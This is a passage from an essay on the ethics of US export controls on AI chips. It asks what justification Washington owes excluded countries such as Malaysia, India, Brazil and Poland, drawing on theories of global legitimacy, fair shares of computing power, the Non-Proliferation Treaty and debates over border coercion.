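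Malaysia's claim also depends on why officials should be accountable. If the purpose is to keep an agency obedient to the legislature that created it, the Government Accountability Office served that purpose when it found that BIS had bypassed Congress, and Malaysia has no complaint. If the purpose is to protect rights, Malaysia has a stronger claim. Kingsbury and his colleagues write that denying someone a required licence generally calls for a prior hearing, specific reasons and the possibility of independent review. But the applicant is the American seller, so a Malaysian data-centre company would still have to claim rights as a third party affected by someone else's licence.

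Kingsbury and his colleagues accept that states often apply lower standards to national security, but leave open how far global rules should do the same. They also acknowledge that most existing proposals would increase accountability to rich countries and companies, and that procedures borrowed from Western law could make an unjust order look respectable.

If BIS held hearings, Switzerland would send good lawyers, while Yemen might send nobody. A published criterion would help Yemen more, because it is free to read. But a poor country may know exactly what to fix and still lack the money to fix it, which neither a hearing nor a published criterion would provide.

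### Secrecy as a reason for distrust

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when an international institution has the right to rule. They argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions in the meantime. A legitimate institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and roughly follow its own stated principles.

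Outsiders can rarely check all this, because insiders know far more about how the institution works. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require that an institution publicly justify its more controversial and important policies, and that critics be able to get the facts they need to challenge both its conduct and the standards by which it is judged. If the institution persistently withholds those facts, they argue, outsiders should presume that it is illegitimate. They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

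India would have been in the buyer's position under the 2025 rule. To judge whether its cap was a sensible precaution, it needed evidence comparing diversion through India with diversion through some of the Tier 1 countries. BIS published no such comparison. On this standard, the omission counts against the rule even if BIS had excellent evidence, because Indians could not know whether it did.

Malaysia could also appeal to the requirement that an institution follow its own stated principles. BIS restricts sales to Malaysia because chips might reach China, yet it considers applications to sell H200s to China directly. BIS can reply that those sales come with conditions and exclude the best chips, so the two policies may be consistent. To show outsiders that they are, BIS would need to publish enough information about diversion.

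Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, which many states set up together. BIS is an agency of one state, answers to American voters through the president and Congress, and never asked India to regard it as a world authority. So it isn't obvious that their standard applies to BIS.

The reasons behind the standard mostly apply to BIS too. BIS knows more than the countries it classifies, and its rules penalize foreigners who break them. Buchanan and Keohane say that democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, and that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside international institutions than within them. It would therefore be strange to demand more openness from those institutions than from a powerful state acting outside them.

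The idea of a right to rule does not apply so easily here. An American firm that declines to sell to an Indian one is not ruling India, and perhaps a government that stops the sale isn't either. But Washington also wants foreign sellers to apply for its licences, and it has warned governments not to "tolerate evasion" of the 2026 rule. It is asking Malaysian customs officers to help enforce American policy. Malaysia can fairly ask why it should obey and help, which is the question Buchanan and Keohane wanted their standard to answer.

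Failing the test means that Malaysia has less reason, apart from fear of the penalties, to respect the rule or spend money enforcing it. It does not establish that the United States has wronged Malaysia by staying silent. Forst's engineer, by contrast, has a complaint that Washington ought to answer whether or not it wants anything from Portugal.

A defender of the controls might reply that results matter more than openness. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even without democracy or fair agreement. If the controls keep dangerous capabilities from hostile armies, that should count in their favour. But foreigners still need some evidence that the controls work before they can give BIS credit for that.

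### Where the demands differ

Forst and Benvenisti wrote at a high level of generality, so the table partly infers what their principles require of an agency like BIS.

| | Public criterion | Explanation for each country | Hearing before the decision | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forst | Yes | Yes, in terms its people could accept | Some real procedure, of no fixed form | Not specified |
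| Benvenisti | Implied by the duty to justify exclusion | Yes | Yes | Worth exploring, but not among the minimal duties |
| Kingsbury and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps weaker for security | Yes, perhaps weaker for security |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Yes, and anyone may challenge it | For controversial and important policies | A timely chance to criticise | Outside critics do much of the checking |

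A public criterion is the easiest of these to defend, but criteria as vague as those for Tier 1 are little use to a country that does not know how it fell short. For a country trying to improve its position, the individual explanation is the most helpful.

Buchanan and Keohane differ from Benvenisti mainly over hearings. Suppose BIS had published a precise test and its evidence on every country, without speaking to anyone in Poland. Buchanan and Keohane might have been fairly satisfied, as long as critics could respond in time. Benvenisti would not have been, because he objects to schemes for helping outsiders that treat them "as objects rather than as agents", and even a careful assessment of Poland would treat Poles that way if none were consulted. The assessment might also be wrong, because Polish officials know things about Poland's customs system that BIS does not.

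### Governments, citizens and companies

Benvenisti cites two ways of deciding who counts as affected, from the philosophers Robert Goodin and Nancy Fraser. Goodin would include anyone a decision might affect. For AI chips, that could mean nearly everybody, including people in Taiwan whom the controls might protect from a better-equipped Chinese army. Fraser would include those subject to the rules that govern their dealings with one another. Her test gives a more manageable group, mainly the companies that buy and sell the chips, the governments expected to prevent smuggling, and perhaps the workers and customers who depend on those companies.

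Autocratic governments are a problem for any theory that begins with individuals. Vietnam was in Tier 2, and its voters cannot remove the ruling party. Buchanan and Keohane hold that such a government cannot make an international institution legitimate by consenting to it, because the government has no legitimacy to pass on. Under Forst's principle of reciprocity, a government that refuses to justify itself to its own people is also badly placed to demand justification from Washington.

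It may still be right to tell the Vietnamese government the reasons, because only it can fix the country's customs service, and explaining a decision to it does not give it a veto or endorse how it rules. Kingsbury and his colleagues also see a case for giving procedural rights to states as such, because states organised on very different principles can accept rules on that basis.

If the United States owes its reasons to the people of an excluded country, a confidential note to their government is not enough. Washington would have to publish as much of its reasoning as it could, so that a Vietnamese company or an exiled critic could read it too.

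A hearing open only to governments can leave some companies with no one to argue for them. People on the Security Council's sanctions list at first had to rely on their own government to make their case, which Kingsbury and his colleagues call highly problematic. A Vietnamese start-up that had fallen out with the ruling party would have the same problem if BIS listened only to governments. Letting companies speak for themselves would help, but it would also let a front company for a Chinese buyer argue its case.

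### Reasons for a decision already made

BIS might explain its decision and listen to Malaysia with no intention of changing anything. Malaysia would then have spent time and legal fees on a formality and, worse, BIS could say afterwards that it had consulted Malaysia.

The shrimp dispute partly supports this worry. The United States changed its procedures after the 1998 ruling but kept the import restrictions, and in 2001 it defeated a new challenge from Malaysia. But exporters now had a clearer explanation of what they had to do to protect turtles, and a country that met the conditions could sell its shrimp. Reasons can therefore be useful to an excluded country even if they don't change the current decision, as long as a later decision could be different.

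Having to give reasons may also change decisions before anyone announces them. If BIS had been required to explain publicly why Portugal belonged in Tier 2 and Spain in Tier 1, an official would have had to write the explanation. There may have been good reasons, but if there weren't, someone might have noticed before the rule came out.

Buchanan and Keohane add that published reasons are useful to people who had no part in the decision. A journalist may know about one shipment and a customs expert about another. An official cannot predict when someone will combine these facts, which makes careless claims riskier.

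If Washington had decided to keep Malaysia on the list whatever Malaysia did, saying so would be honest and would save Malaysia some expense, but a hearing would be pointless because it could not change the decision. Benvenisti's duty to accommodate foreigners when states can do so without loss to themselves rules out such a refusal, because officials cannot know whether a concession would involve a loss if they have resolved not to consider one.

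### Allies, neutral countries and adversaries

It seems natural for a country to owe more to its allies. McCrudden suggests that duties abroad might rest on self-interest, promises, or membership of a community, all of which would favour allies. Poland could appeal to its NATO membership, and Singapore to the declarations it had signed. Switzerland would have fewer such grounds, and China even fewer.

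Benvenisti rejects that limit. The minimal duties he describes apply whether or not other states reciprocate, although a government may consider the lack of reciprocity when it decides. Forst's right belongs to every individual, so a Chinese student has it as much as a Polish one.

On this view, the United States has the same duty to China as to Portugal, but the duty can be much easier to meet in China's case. Washington can tell Chinese citizens that it will not supply computing power to an army it may have to fight. Their own government restricts strategic exports for similar reasons, so they would struggle to object that Americans are claiming a right they deny to others. A short public statement might be enough, and a hearing could be little more than an exchange between diplomats. Restrictions are harder to explain to Portugal, which is an ally, and to Switzerland, which threatens nobody.

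Haiti is an even harder case. A Haitian university might ask why it faces a presumption of denial for chips that a university in the neighboring Dominican Republic could buy. Haiti is in the barred group because of the arms embargo, but that doesn't explain why the university should go without the chips.

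## The view that excluded countries are owed a fair share of computing power

Even if BIS explained itself fully to the Haitian university and gave it a hearing, the university would still have no chips. Some critics think this lack of chips is the real injustice. They think countries increasingly need AI computing power to run good hospitals, do science and earn a living, and they object that a handful of countries have most of it.

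### Where the chips are and who owns them

Nobody publishes a full inventory, because cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret. Researchers have had to count indirectly.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) studied nine public cloud companies, which rent computing power to anyone who pays and have about 70 per cent of the world market. They counted the companies' cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres in one area, and recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. The European Union had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. In nine of the 33 countries, the chips were suitable for running models but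 not for training them.

This method treats a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with 100,000, which the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* calls the method's main limitation. It also leaves out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies build for themselves. The United States had a fifth of the regions with AI chips, but its share of the computing power is much larger.

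Customs records give a better idea of quantity, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging and then cross a border. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and estimates of domestic production to put the American share of the computing power added since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, including the 18 old Tier 1 partners. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

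Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located.

Poor countries have very little computing power. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 per cent of the world's people but about 1 per cent of the capacity of its 500 leading supercomputers. Many of those machines do science rather than AI, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI capacity. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts more than 150 countries with no AI computing hub.

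An unequal distribution of computing power is not necessarily unfair. Most countries have no car factory, and few people think they are owed one. To show that the distribution is unfair, critics need to say what a fair one would be, and they could mean at least three things by "fair".

### A minimum for clinics, schools and laboratories

The most modest claim is that every country should have enough computing power for health care, science and public services. This has some legal basis in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, which recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, though the United States signed the covenant without ratifying it. It also has a philosophical basis in Henry Shue's argument, in *Basic Rights* (1980), that people need certain things, such as physical security and food, before they can enjoy any other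 right. AI chips are not such a necessity today. But if clinics came to depend on AI as they now depend on electricity, a country without AI would be in serious trouble, and even Nagel's duty to relieve extreme need might apply.

There is no agreed figure for the minimum, but a rough calculation allows a comparison with the 2025 cap of about 50,000 H100s. Suppose everyone in a country gets one answer a day from an AI model about an illness, a lesson or a benefit claim. Each answer is 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Assume that an H100 running a mid-sized model produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and that the country needs three times its average capacity to cope with busy hours. One chip can then serve 28,800 people.

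| Country | People per chip if the country filled its cap | Chips needed for one answer per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 11 | about 20 |
| Brazil | 4,300 | about 7,400 |
| India | 29,000 | about 50,000 |

Malta could have met this minimum with a single small order, without using any of its cap. Brazil would have used about 15 per cent of its cap. India would have needed its entire cap, leaving nothing for science or training models in Indian languages. By late 2025, the Indian government had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips of various kinds for researchers and start-ups.

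The result depends a lot on what people ask the models to do. Hawkins and colleagues quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that reasoning models and AI agents need easily 100 times more computation than the company had expected a year earlier. Huang sells the chips, so his claim deserves some scepticism. But if countries needed 100 times the amount in the table, Brazil would need about 15 times its cap, while Malta would still use less than a twentieth of its own.

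American cloud companies and approved local ones could have added chips outside the cap, so even India might have reached the minimum. Supporters of the minimum therefore have a fairly weak case against the 2025 rule, except on behalf of the most populous countries and the barred countries.

The cap hardly mattered for the poorest countries in Tier 2. CSIS estimated that buying all the chips it allowed would have cost roughly $1.25 billion, and the World Bank reports that low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space. These countries would benefit from a right to a minimum amount of computing power only if somebody paid for it. The duty to pay would presumably fall on rich countries generally, and it's hard to see why it should fall on the US Commerce Department in particular.

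### A fair chance to build an industry

A more ambitious claim is that countries should have a fair opportunity to develop, including a chance to compete in AI. Charles Beitz gave the classic argument for this kind of view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that countries that trade and invest with one another take part in a shared economic scheme, so the inequalities it produces need the same sort of justification as inequalities within one country. On this view, a talented engineer in São Paulo should have roughly the same prospects as an equally talented one in Seattle.

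The 2025 rule does badly by this standard. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of 500 machines, reports that the leading one in March 2025 had 200,000 AI chips and hardware that cost $7 billion. The cap allowed all of Brazil's ordinary buyers together a quarter as many chips over three years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so after two years a fixed cap would be about a sixth as large relative to world sales. Giving São Paulo a fair chance was close to the opposite of what BIS wanted, which was to keep frontier training at home.

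It is less clear that Brazil would have had many more chips without the rule. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports an earlier census from October 2023, when Brazil could buy advanced chips freely. It found only nine cloud regions in the world offering the H100, then the newest chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Brazil's only region with AI chips had a model from 2017. The paper suggests that new chips reach American sites first because Nvidia's distribution is strongest there, and that early demand and economies of scale then keep the industry where it started.

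Electricity is another obstacle. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that the time needed to get one running mattered more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in Tier 1 and could have bought as many chips as they wanted, but the paper's authors note that none of the three had a major AI cluster known to be operating.

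An objection that John Rawls made to global equality in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) is relevant here. Rawls imagined two countries that start with the same wealth. One decides to industrialise and the other prefers a quieter life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls did not think the richer country should have to share the difference. By the same reasoning, if a country has few chips because it takes seven years to connect a data centre to the grid, other countries may owe it nothing.

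That is a good objection to handing out chips, but it also counts against the caps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India would rise from fifth to second place in their ranking if it could get data centres running a year sooner. If India achieved this by spending heavily on power lines and faster permits, a cap would stop it from benefiting from its own effort. Malaysia and India, the two countries that CSIS expected the cap to hurt most, were among those that had done the most to prepare. The best argument for fair opportunity therefore supports removing barriers much more than it supports a guaranteed share.

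### The same rule for the same risk

A third claim is that countries posing similar risks should get similar treatment, however much computing power each is allowed. Someone can accept this without believing in global equality or a right to chips. Under this claim, BIS should have either treated Portugal like Spain or shown that Portugal was riskier, and it published no such comparison.

The uniform cap within Tier 2 is harder to assess. Giving India the same cap as Malta looks absurd if the aim is to treat people equally. An equal cap makes some sense as a way to limit diversion, which was BIS's concern, because 50,000 chips smuggled out of Malta would be just as useful to the Chinese army as 50,000 smuggled out of India. But the same reasoning would have called for a cap on Spain, which was in Tier 1 and had none.

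Non-discrimination also allows BIS to be stricter with a country when it has evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though differences in how the two countries record trade might explain part of it. This evidence would justify treating Malaysia differently from Poland, but it would not justify treating Brazil like Malaysia, which BIS did in November 2026 without publishing comparable figures for Brazil.

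The weakness of this version is that BIS could satisfy it by capping every country's access. Portugal would no longer be worse off than Spain, but Portuguese hospitals would have gained nothing. Someone who wants those hospitals to benefit has to argue for the minimum as well.

### What countries without nuclear weapons got in return

Governments have tried before to share a technology that is both useful and dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides countries more bluntly than the tiers did. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm they are not diverting nuclear material.

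Those countries received two main promises in return. Under Article IV, every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing regions. Under Article VI, all members, including the five with weapons, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

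Under a similar treaty for chips, Poland might promise not to pass them on to barred buyers and agree to let international inspectors count the chips it has. Polish companies could then buy what they wanted on the same terms as Spanish companies, and the United States would accept some limit on its own most dangerous uses of AI.

The 2025 rule included parts of this bargain, since Polish companies and the Polish government could have earned larger quotas by accepting safeguards. But Poland would have had no right to those quotas, because BIS could revoke a company's approval or rewrite the rule. Spain would still have had better terms however well Poland complied, and the United States did not offer to limit its own use of AI.

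The US government would also have decided alone whether Poland was keeping its commitments. When IAEA inspectors suspect a country of cheating, the agency's board of 35 governments decides whether to report it to the UN Security Council, and the country can put its case to the board. The five countries listed in 2026 have no similar process and no promise of supply if they stop diversion.

In practice, the nuclear bargain has been less generous than the text of Article IV suggests, and bargaining power matters a good deal in nuclear trade too. The article does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor to any other. American companies can generally export reactors only to countries that have signed a separate agreement with Washington. The United Arab Emirates got one in 2009 after promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a promise the treaty does not require. India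 never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a bomb using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, but in 2008 they exempted India from one of the group's main rules.

The comparison has other limits. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up something important by signing the treaty, so they can demand what they were promised. Poland has signed no AI treaty and given up nothing comparable. Supporters of a right to chips therefore cannot claim that the United States has broken an agreement, though they can use the treaty as a model for a new one.

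Inspection is also easier for uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI chip can predict the shape of proteins or help to design a weapon. Counting chips would show whether those sold to Poland were still there, but not what they were used for. A nuclear-style bargain is therefore much better suited to preventing diversion than misuse.

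### Resolutions without chips

Governments have talked about the AI divide at the United Nations for several years. In March 2024, ten months before BIS published the tiers, the General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution in which members resolved to bridge that divide. In July 2024 it adopted a second, sponsored by China, calling for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China presumably had American export controls in mind, although it had its own reasons for objecting to them and was not later placed in Tier 2. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and neither is binding.

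*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, came closer to endorsing a minimum. It proposed a global fund, which would accept computing power as well as money, to put "a floor under the AI divide". The UN's members then adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to improving access to computing power and exploring voluntary ways to pay for it. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for such a fund. At CSIS's price, that would buy less than two and a half times the number of chips allowed under one country's cap.

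In April 2025, African governments met in Kigali and proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Landymore's *Artificial Inequality* quotes Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, describing the shortage of computing power as a question of "the sovereignty of our digital future".

None of these governments or UN bodies has established that a country has a right to buy American chips. They have mostly asked for voluntary help, which is easier to agree on but also to ignore. Still, the American resolution makes it awkward for the United States to say that other countries have no legitimate interest in how AI is distributed.

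### Who would pay, and would renting do?

One objection is that chips are private goods, which Nvidia and its suppliers spent enormous sums developing. This is a strong objection to giving poor countries free chips, though governments do sometimes limit private claims to meet a public need. In 2001, for example, the WTO's members confirmed that a country could license the production of a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. The precedent is less useful for chips, because a country allowed to copy an H100 would still have no factory able to make one.

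The objection does not apply to the Polish company, which was willing to pay Nvidia the full price. Nvidia wanted the sale, and its property rights gave it no reason to refuse the order.

Another objection is that armies and hospitals use the same chips, so a fair share for one is a fair share for the other. This objection is weakest against the claim that countries are owed a minimum share. Twenty chips for Maltese clinics would not threaten anyone, and BIS already allowed small orders in Tier 2 without a licence. The objection also does little to explain why Haitian clinics should face a presumption of denial for the same number of chips. It is strongest against the most ambitious version of the view, that excluded countries are owed a fair chance to train the most advanced models, because those are the models BIS feared.

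A country may also not need chips of its own. Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that people can use AI chips remotely from anywhere. The World Bank notes that most organisations rent, which spares them the cost of building a data centre and replacing its hardware every few years. Renting is probably the better choice for a small country that wants AI in its clinics. The drawbacks are higher costs for heavy long-term use, slower responses if the data centre is far away, and dependence on a foreign supplier. Participants in a discussion at Duke University warned that countries which rely on other people's infrastructure lose bargaining power over prices and access.

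Hosting a data centre does not necessarily end a country's dependence on the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. If Washington ordered those companies to cut off a customer, the customer might lose access even if the data centre was in Warsaw. Owning the land would not let a government simply take over the business, because it would still need the operator's software, spare parts and staff.

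The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which countries pool enough computing power of their own to make their dependence on others reversible. They could rent computing power for everyday use and keep the shared machines for emergencies. The minimum share would then also serve to keep a country's hospitals running while it found another supplier, which would take far fewer chips than competing with OpenAI.

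The Haitian university could rent 100 H100s today, well below the 2026 rule's threshold of roughly 760 for customers from arms-embargoed countries. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a year's use would cost about $1.75 million, which few Haitian institutions could afford. The World Bank puts low-income countries' share of American cloud exports at approximately zero.

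## Whether denying chips is a refusal to sell or power over other countries

A Haitian university that rents chips from an American cloud company can use them only while that company is willing and legally able to serve it. Some people see nothing wrong with this, because they think the US government may choose its country's customers and nobody has to sell to everyone. Others think the government is controlling what foreigners can do in their own countries and owes them a justification. The disagreement matters because even Michael Blake, whose theory helps the first group, held that a state must justify itself to anyone it coerces. That duty does not arise if the chip controls are just a refusal to sell.

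Philosophers have argued for years about a similar question, which is whether a guarded border coerces the people it keeps out.

### Jane, Peter and the Thai restaurant

Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that foreigners are entitled to a say in how a state controls its borders. He reasons that a democratic state must justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it by letting them take part in decisions about its use, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.

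Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Abizadeh takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's will. On Abizadeh's account, a state's threat can coerce someone only if:

1. the state tells the person that it will do something if they act in a certain way;
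2. the person thinks this would leave them worse off, which gives them a reason not to act;
3. the state makes the threat because it expects it to have that effect;
4. the person believes the state can and will carry it out.

Abizadeh thinks that when a state threatens physical force under these conditions, the threat invades the person's independence, however many good options remain. The person need not want to do what the state forbids. For example, a Zambian who has never considered moving to Texas is subject to American border coercion, just like one whom guards turn back.

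David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that this confuses coercion with prevention. In one of his examples, recounted by Nguyen in *The Debate of Immigration* (2014), a mugger with a knife coerces you because he makes you do one particular thing, which is to hand over your money. In another, Jane tells Peter she will have dinner with him anywhere except at a Thai restaurant. Peter has lost an option, but he can still choose freely among the others. Miller thinks border controls are more like Jane's condition. Guards may coerce someone who gets past the fence, but the rule against entry is only preventive. He thinks the state has to justify the rule because it restricts freedom, but that this doesn't give outsiders a right to vote on it.

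Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes to the Thai restaurant. He can still eat anywhere else, yet she is plainly coercing him. A law against murder also rules out only one kind of act, and few people would deny that it is coercive.

Abizadeh seems right that a threat of force can coerce someone who has many other options. It is less clear that everyone under such a threat should get a vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, which would exclude many foreigners.

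Miller and Nguyen agree on some points that matter for chips. Both accept that preventing someone from doing something invades their autonomy if it leaves them with too few valuable options. Nguyen adds that the importance of the lost option also matters, since being unable to move to another country can change a person's whole life in a way that missing a Thai dinner can't. Miller also thinks excluded people have some claims. In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, he compares a state to a selective university. Rejected applicants get no vote on admissions, but the university should use criteria that fit its purposes and follow proper procedures.

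If the same applies to chips, Brazil would have no right to vote on BIS's rules, but it could expect BIS to apply a sensible test fairly. That is much of what Malaysia wanted, and the argument for it comes from a philosopher who defends the state's right to exclude.

### Where the comparison with borders fails

Suppose a Californian company wants to ship servers to São Paulo and BIS refuses a licence. The US government is threatening the Californian seller, who can vote in American elections. The Brazilian buyer has lost an option, but no American official will use force against them for placing an order. For the buyer, the refusal looks more like prevention than coercion, even on Abizadeh's definition, unless Brazil has no adequate alternative.

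A seller outside the United States has a stronger complaint. Abizadeh thinks that if a state's law claims authority over foreigners abroad, the state has to justify the law to them, just as it has to justify its border laws. Most laws, he notes, do not address outsiders. A Nigerian law against gay sex in Nigeria, for example, does not threaten an American who stays at home. But under the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, one of his examples of a law that does claim such authority, the United States threatens foreign companies that do business with Cuba.

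The foreign direct product rule, through which BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips, belongs in the same category. A Mexican who ships such a chip to Brazil without a required licence risks a fine, loss of access to American goods, and possibly prison. American police can't make arrests in Mexico, but the United States can ask other governments for help. Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, spent almost three years in Vancouver fighting extradition to the United States on fraud charges connected with sanctions on Iran. On Abizadeh's theory, the Mexican seller has a clearer claim to a justification than the Brazilian buyer, even though Brazil is the country on BIS's list.

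The buyer might answer that Washington is using the seller to control the buyer. Governments similarly fine airlines for carrying passengers without the right papers, so that a check-in clerk abroad keeps the traveller out. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* calls this hidden coercion and argues that states cannot justify it. The comparison only partly helps the Brazilian buyer, because a traveller who got past the clerk would still meet border guards, while a buyer who found a willing seller would have the servers.

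Some other differences between chips and borders weaken the case for the controls. Miller's main argument for letting a state control immigration is that newcomers eventually become citizens and change who makes the country's decisions. Selling chips abroad doesn't add citizens, so defenders of the controls have to rely on security instead, which is a good reason only if the chips are likely to reach a hostile army.

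A migrant mostly needs border guards to leave them alone, while a chip buyer needs somebody to supply an expensive product. Hardly anyone would call it coercion if Nvidia decided by itself not to sell to Brazil, but the US government is stopping a sale that both the company and the buyer want.

Defenders can reply that anyone who builds a factory with American machines accepts the conditions attached to them. This is fair for a chip factory in Taiwan, which has lawyers to review the regulations. The argument is weaker for a Mexican firm that only puts finished chips into servers. It is also weaker when the US government changes the conditions after the machines are installed, as it did when it extended the rule worldwide in 2025.

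Calling a policy a refusal to sell or an exercise of power over other countries does not show how much harm it does. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, notes that Miller treats prevention and coercion as two ends of a spectrum, with prevention needing less justification. Mendoza objects that on this view even an American strategy that drove migrants into dangerous deserts, where thousands died, would count as prevention. The chip controls are nothing like that strategy, but Brazil would still be right to ask what it loses under them, whichever label the US government uses.

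### A Brazilian order for 100 servers

Suppose a Brazilian company orders 100 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia designs the chips in California, a factory in Taiwan makes them, and a company in Mexico puts them into the servers. At 36,000 TPP (total processing performance) per chip, the order comes to 28.8 million TPP.

The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, so the chips are under American jurisdiction from the time they leave Taiwan, but licence requirements differ from step to step.

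| Step | Who must comply | If the buyer is Brazilian-owned | If the buyer is American-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips go from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly | The shipper in Taiwan | Apparently no licence for this leg | Same |
| Servers go from Mexico to São Paulo | The Mexican company, or whoever ships them | Licence | Report instead of a licence |
| The buyer sells 20 servers to a Brazilian-owned firm in Recife | The buyer | Licence | Licence |
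| The data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | The operator, or whoever makes the transfer | Licence | Licence |

The table covers the case where no Chinese-owned company takes part in the first three steps and the São Paulo data centre has no large Chinese customer when the servers arrive. If the Mexican company knows about such a customer when it ships the servers, it needs a licence regardless of who owns the buyer.

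When the Brazilian company orders the servers, it has to wait while a Mexican company applies for a licence from an office in Washington. The Brazilian company is legally required to apply only when it wants to pass the servers on.

The sale to Recife is the hardest step to describe as a refusal to sell. According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirement covers transactions "to or within" the five listed countries. Two Brazilian companies therefore need American permission to trade servers that one of them has already paid for. Private sellers sometimes restrict resale too, but a buyer can negotiate those terms before signing. The Brazilian owner could not negotiate with BIS, and the requirement may cover servers it imported before Brazil was listed.

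The control on Chinese customers goes further still. Morrison Foerster note that it applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A reseller abroad also cannot avoid it by showing that American parts are only a small share of a foreign-made product, a defence that works for many other goods.

Making it easier for American-owned buyers to get chips also gives the US government influence over who owns Brazil's data centres, which is a bigger power than deciding which chips leave the United States.

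### What Poland has to fear while it can still buy

Poland is in a better position than Brazil because Polish companies rarely need a licence now. But the Commerce Secretary could still add Poland to the list, and Singapore's experience shows that friendly relations and membership in a favoured country group are not enough to prevent that.

Philip Pettit (2016) argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that you are unfree in a choice if someone else can interfere in it without your permission or control, even if they never do. He calls this domination. A kindly colonial government might treat its subjects well for decades, but they would still depend on its goodwill. Pettit extends the idea to countries, holding that no free people should be under another state's arbitrary power. On this view, Washington could dominate Poland in its choice of whether to build a data centre even if it approved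 every Polish order for chips.

The theory needs some limit, because any seller can stop selling. The Netherlands could halt exports of the machines that make advanced chips, but it would be odd to conclude that the Dutch dominate the United States. Pettit's definition of domination allows for degrees. Someone's power over you is greatest when they can interfere without consequences for themselves and nobody can oppose them. The Dutch government would face severe American retaliation if it halted exports, while Washington would face much less from Poland if it denied Poland chips.

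Whether refusing to sell counts as interference is also debatable. In his earlier book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit suggested that it can, giving the example of a pharmacist who has no good reason for refusing to sell an urgently needed medicine. The urgent need and the lack of a good reason both matter, since a pharmacist may refuse to sell sweets, or to sell a medicine to someone who plans to poison a neighbour. Most countries currently need AI chips more than sweets but less than urgent medicine. A country that refuses to sell chips because it claims the buyer will pass them to a hostile army is giving a reason like the pharmacist's worry about poison, and it should have some evidence for the claim.

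Pettit's view does not imply that Poland has a right to chips or to vote in Washington. In *Domination and migration*, Honohan (2014) applies the same idea of freedom to borders and concludes that states should accept limits on their discretion, but need not open their borders or justify their controls democratically to everyone. A useful limit for Poland might be a notice period before BIS could add it to the list, or a published test that BIS had to apply. Either would reduce Washington's arbitrary power over Poland without giving Poland more chips.

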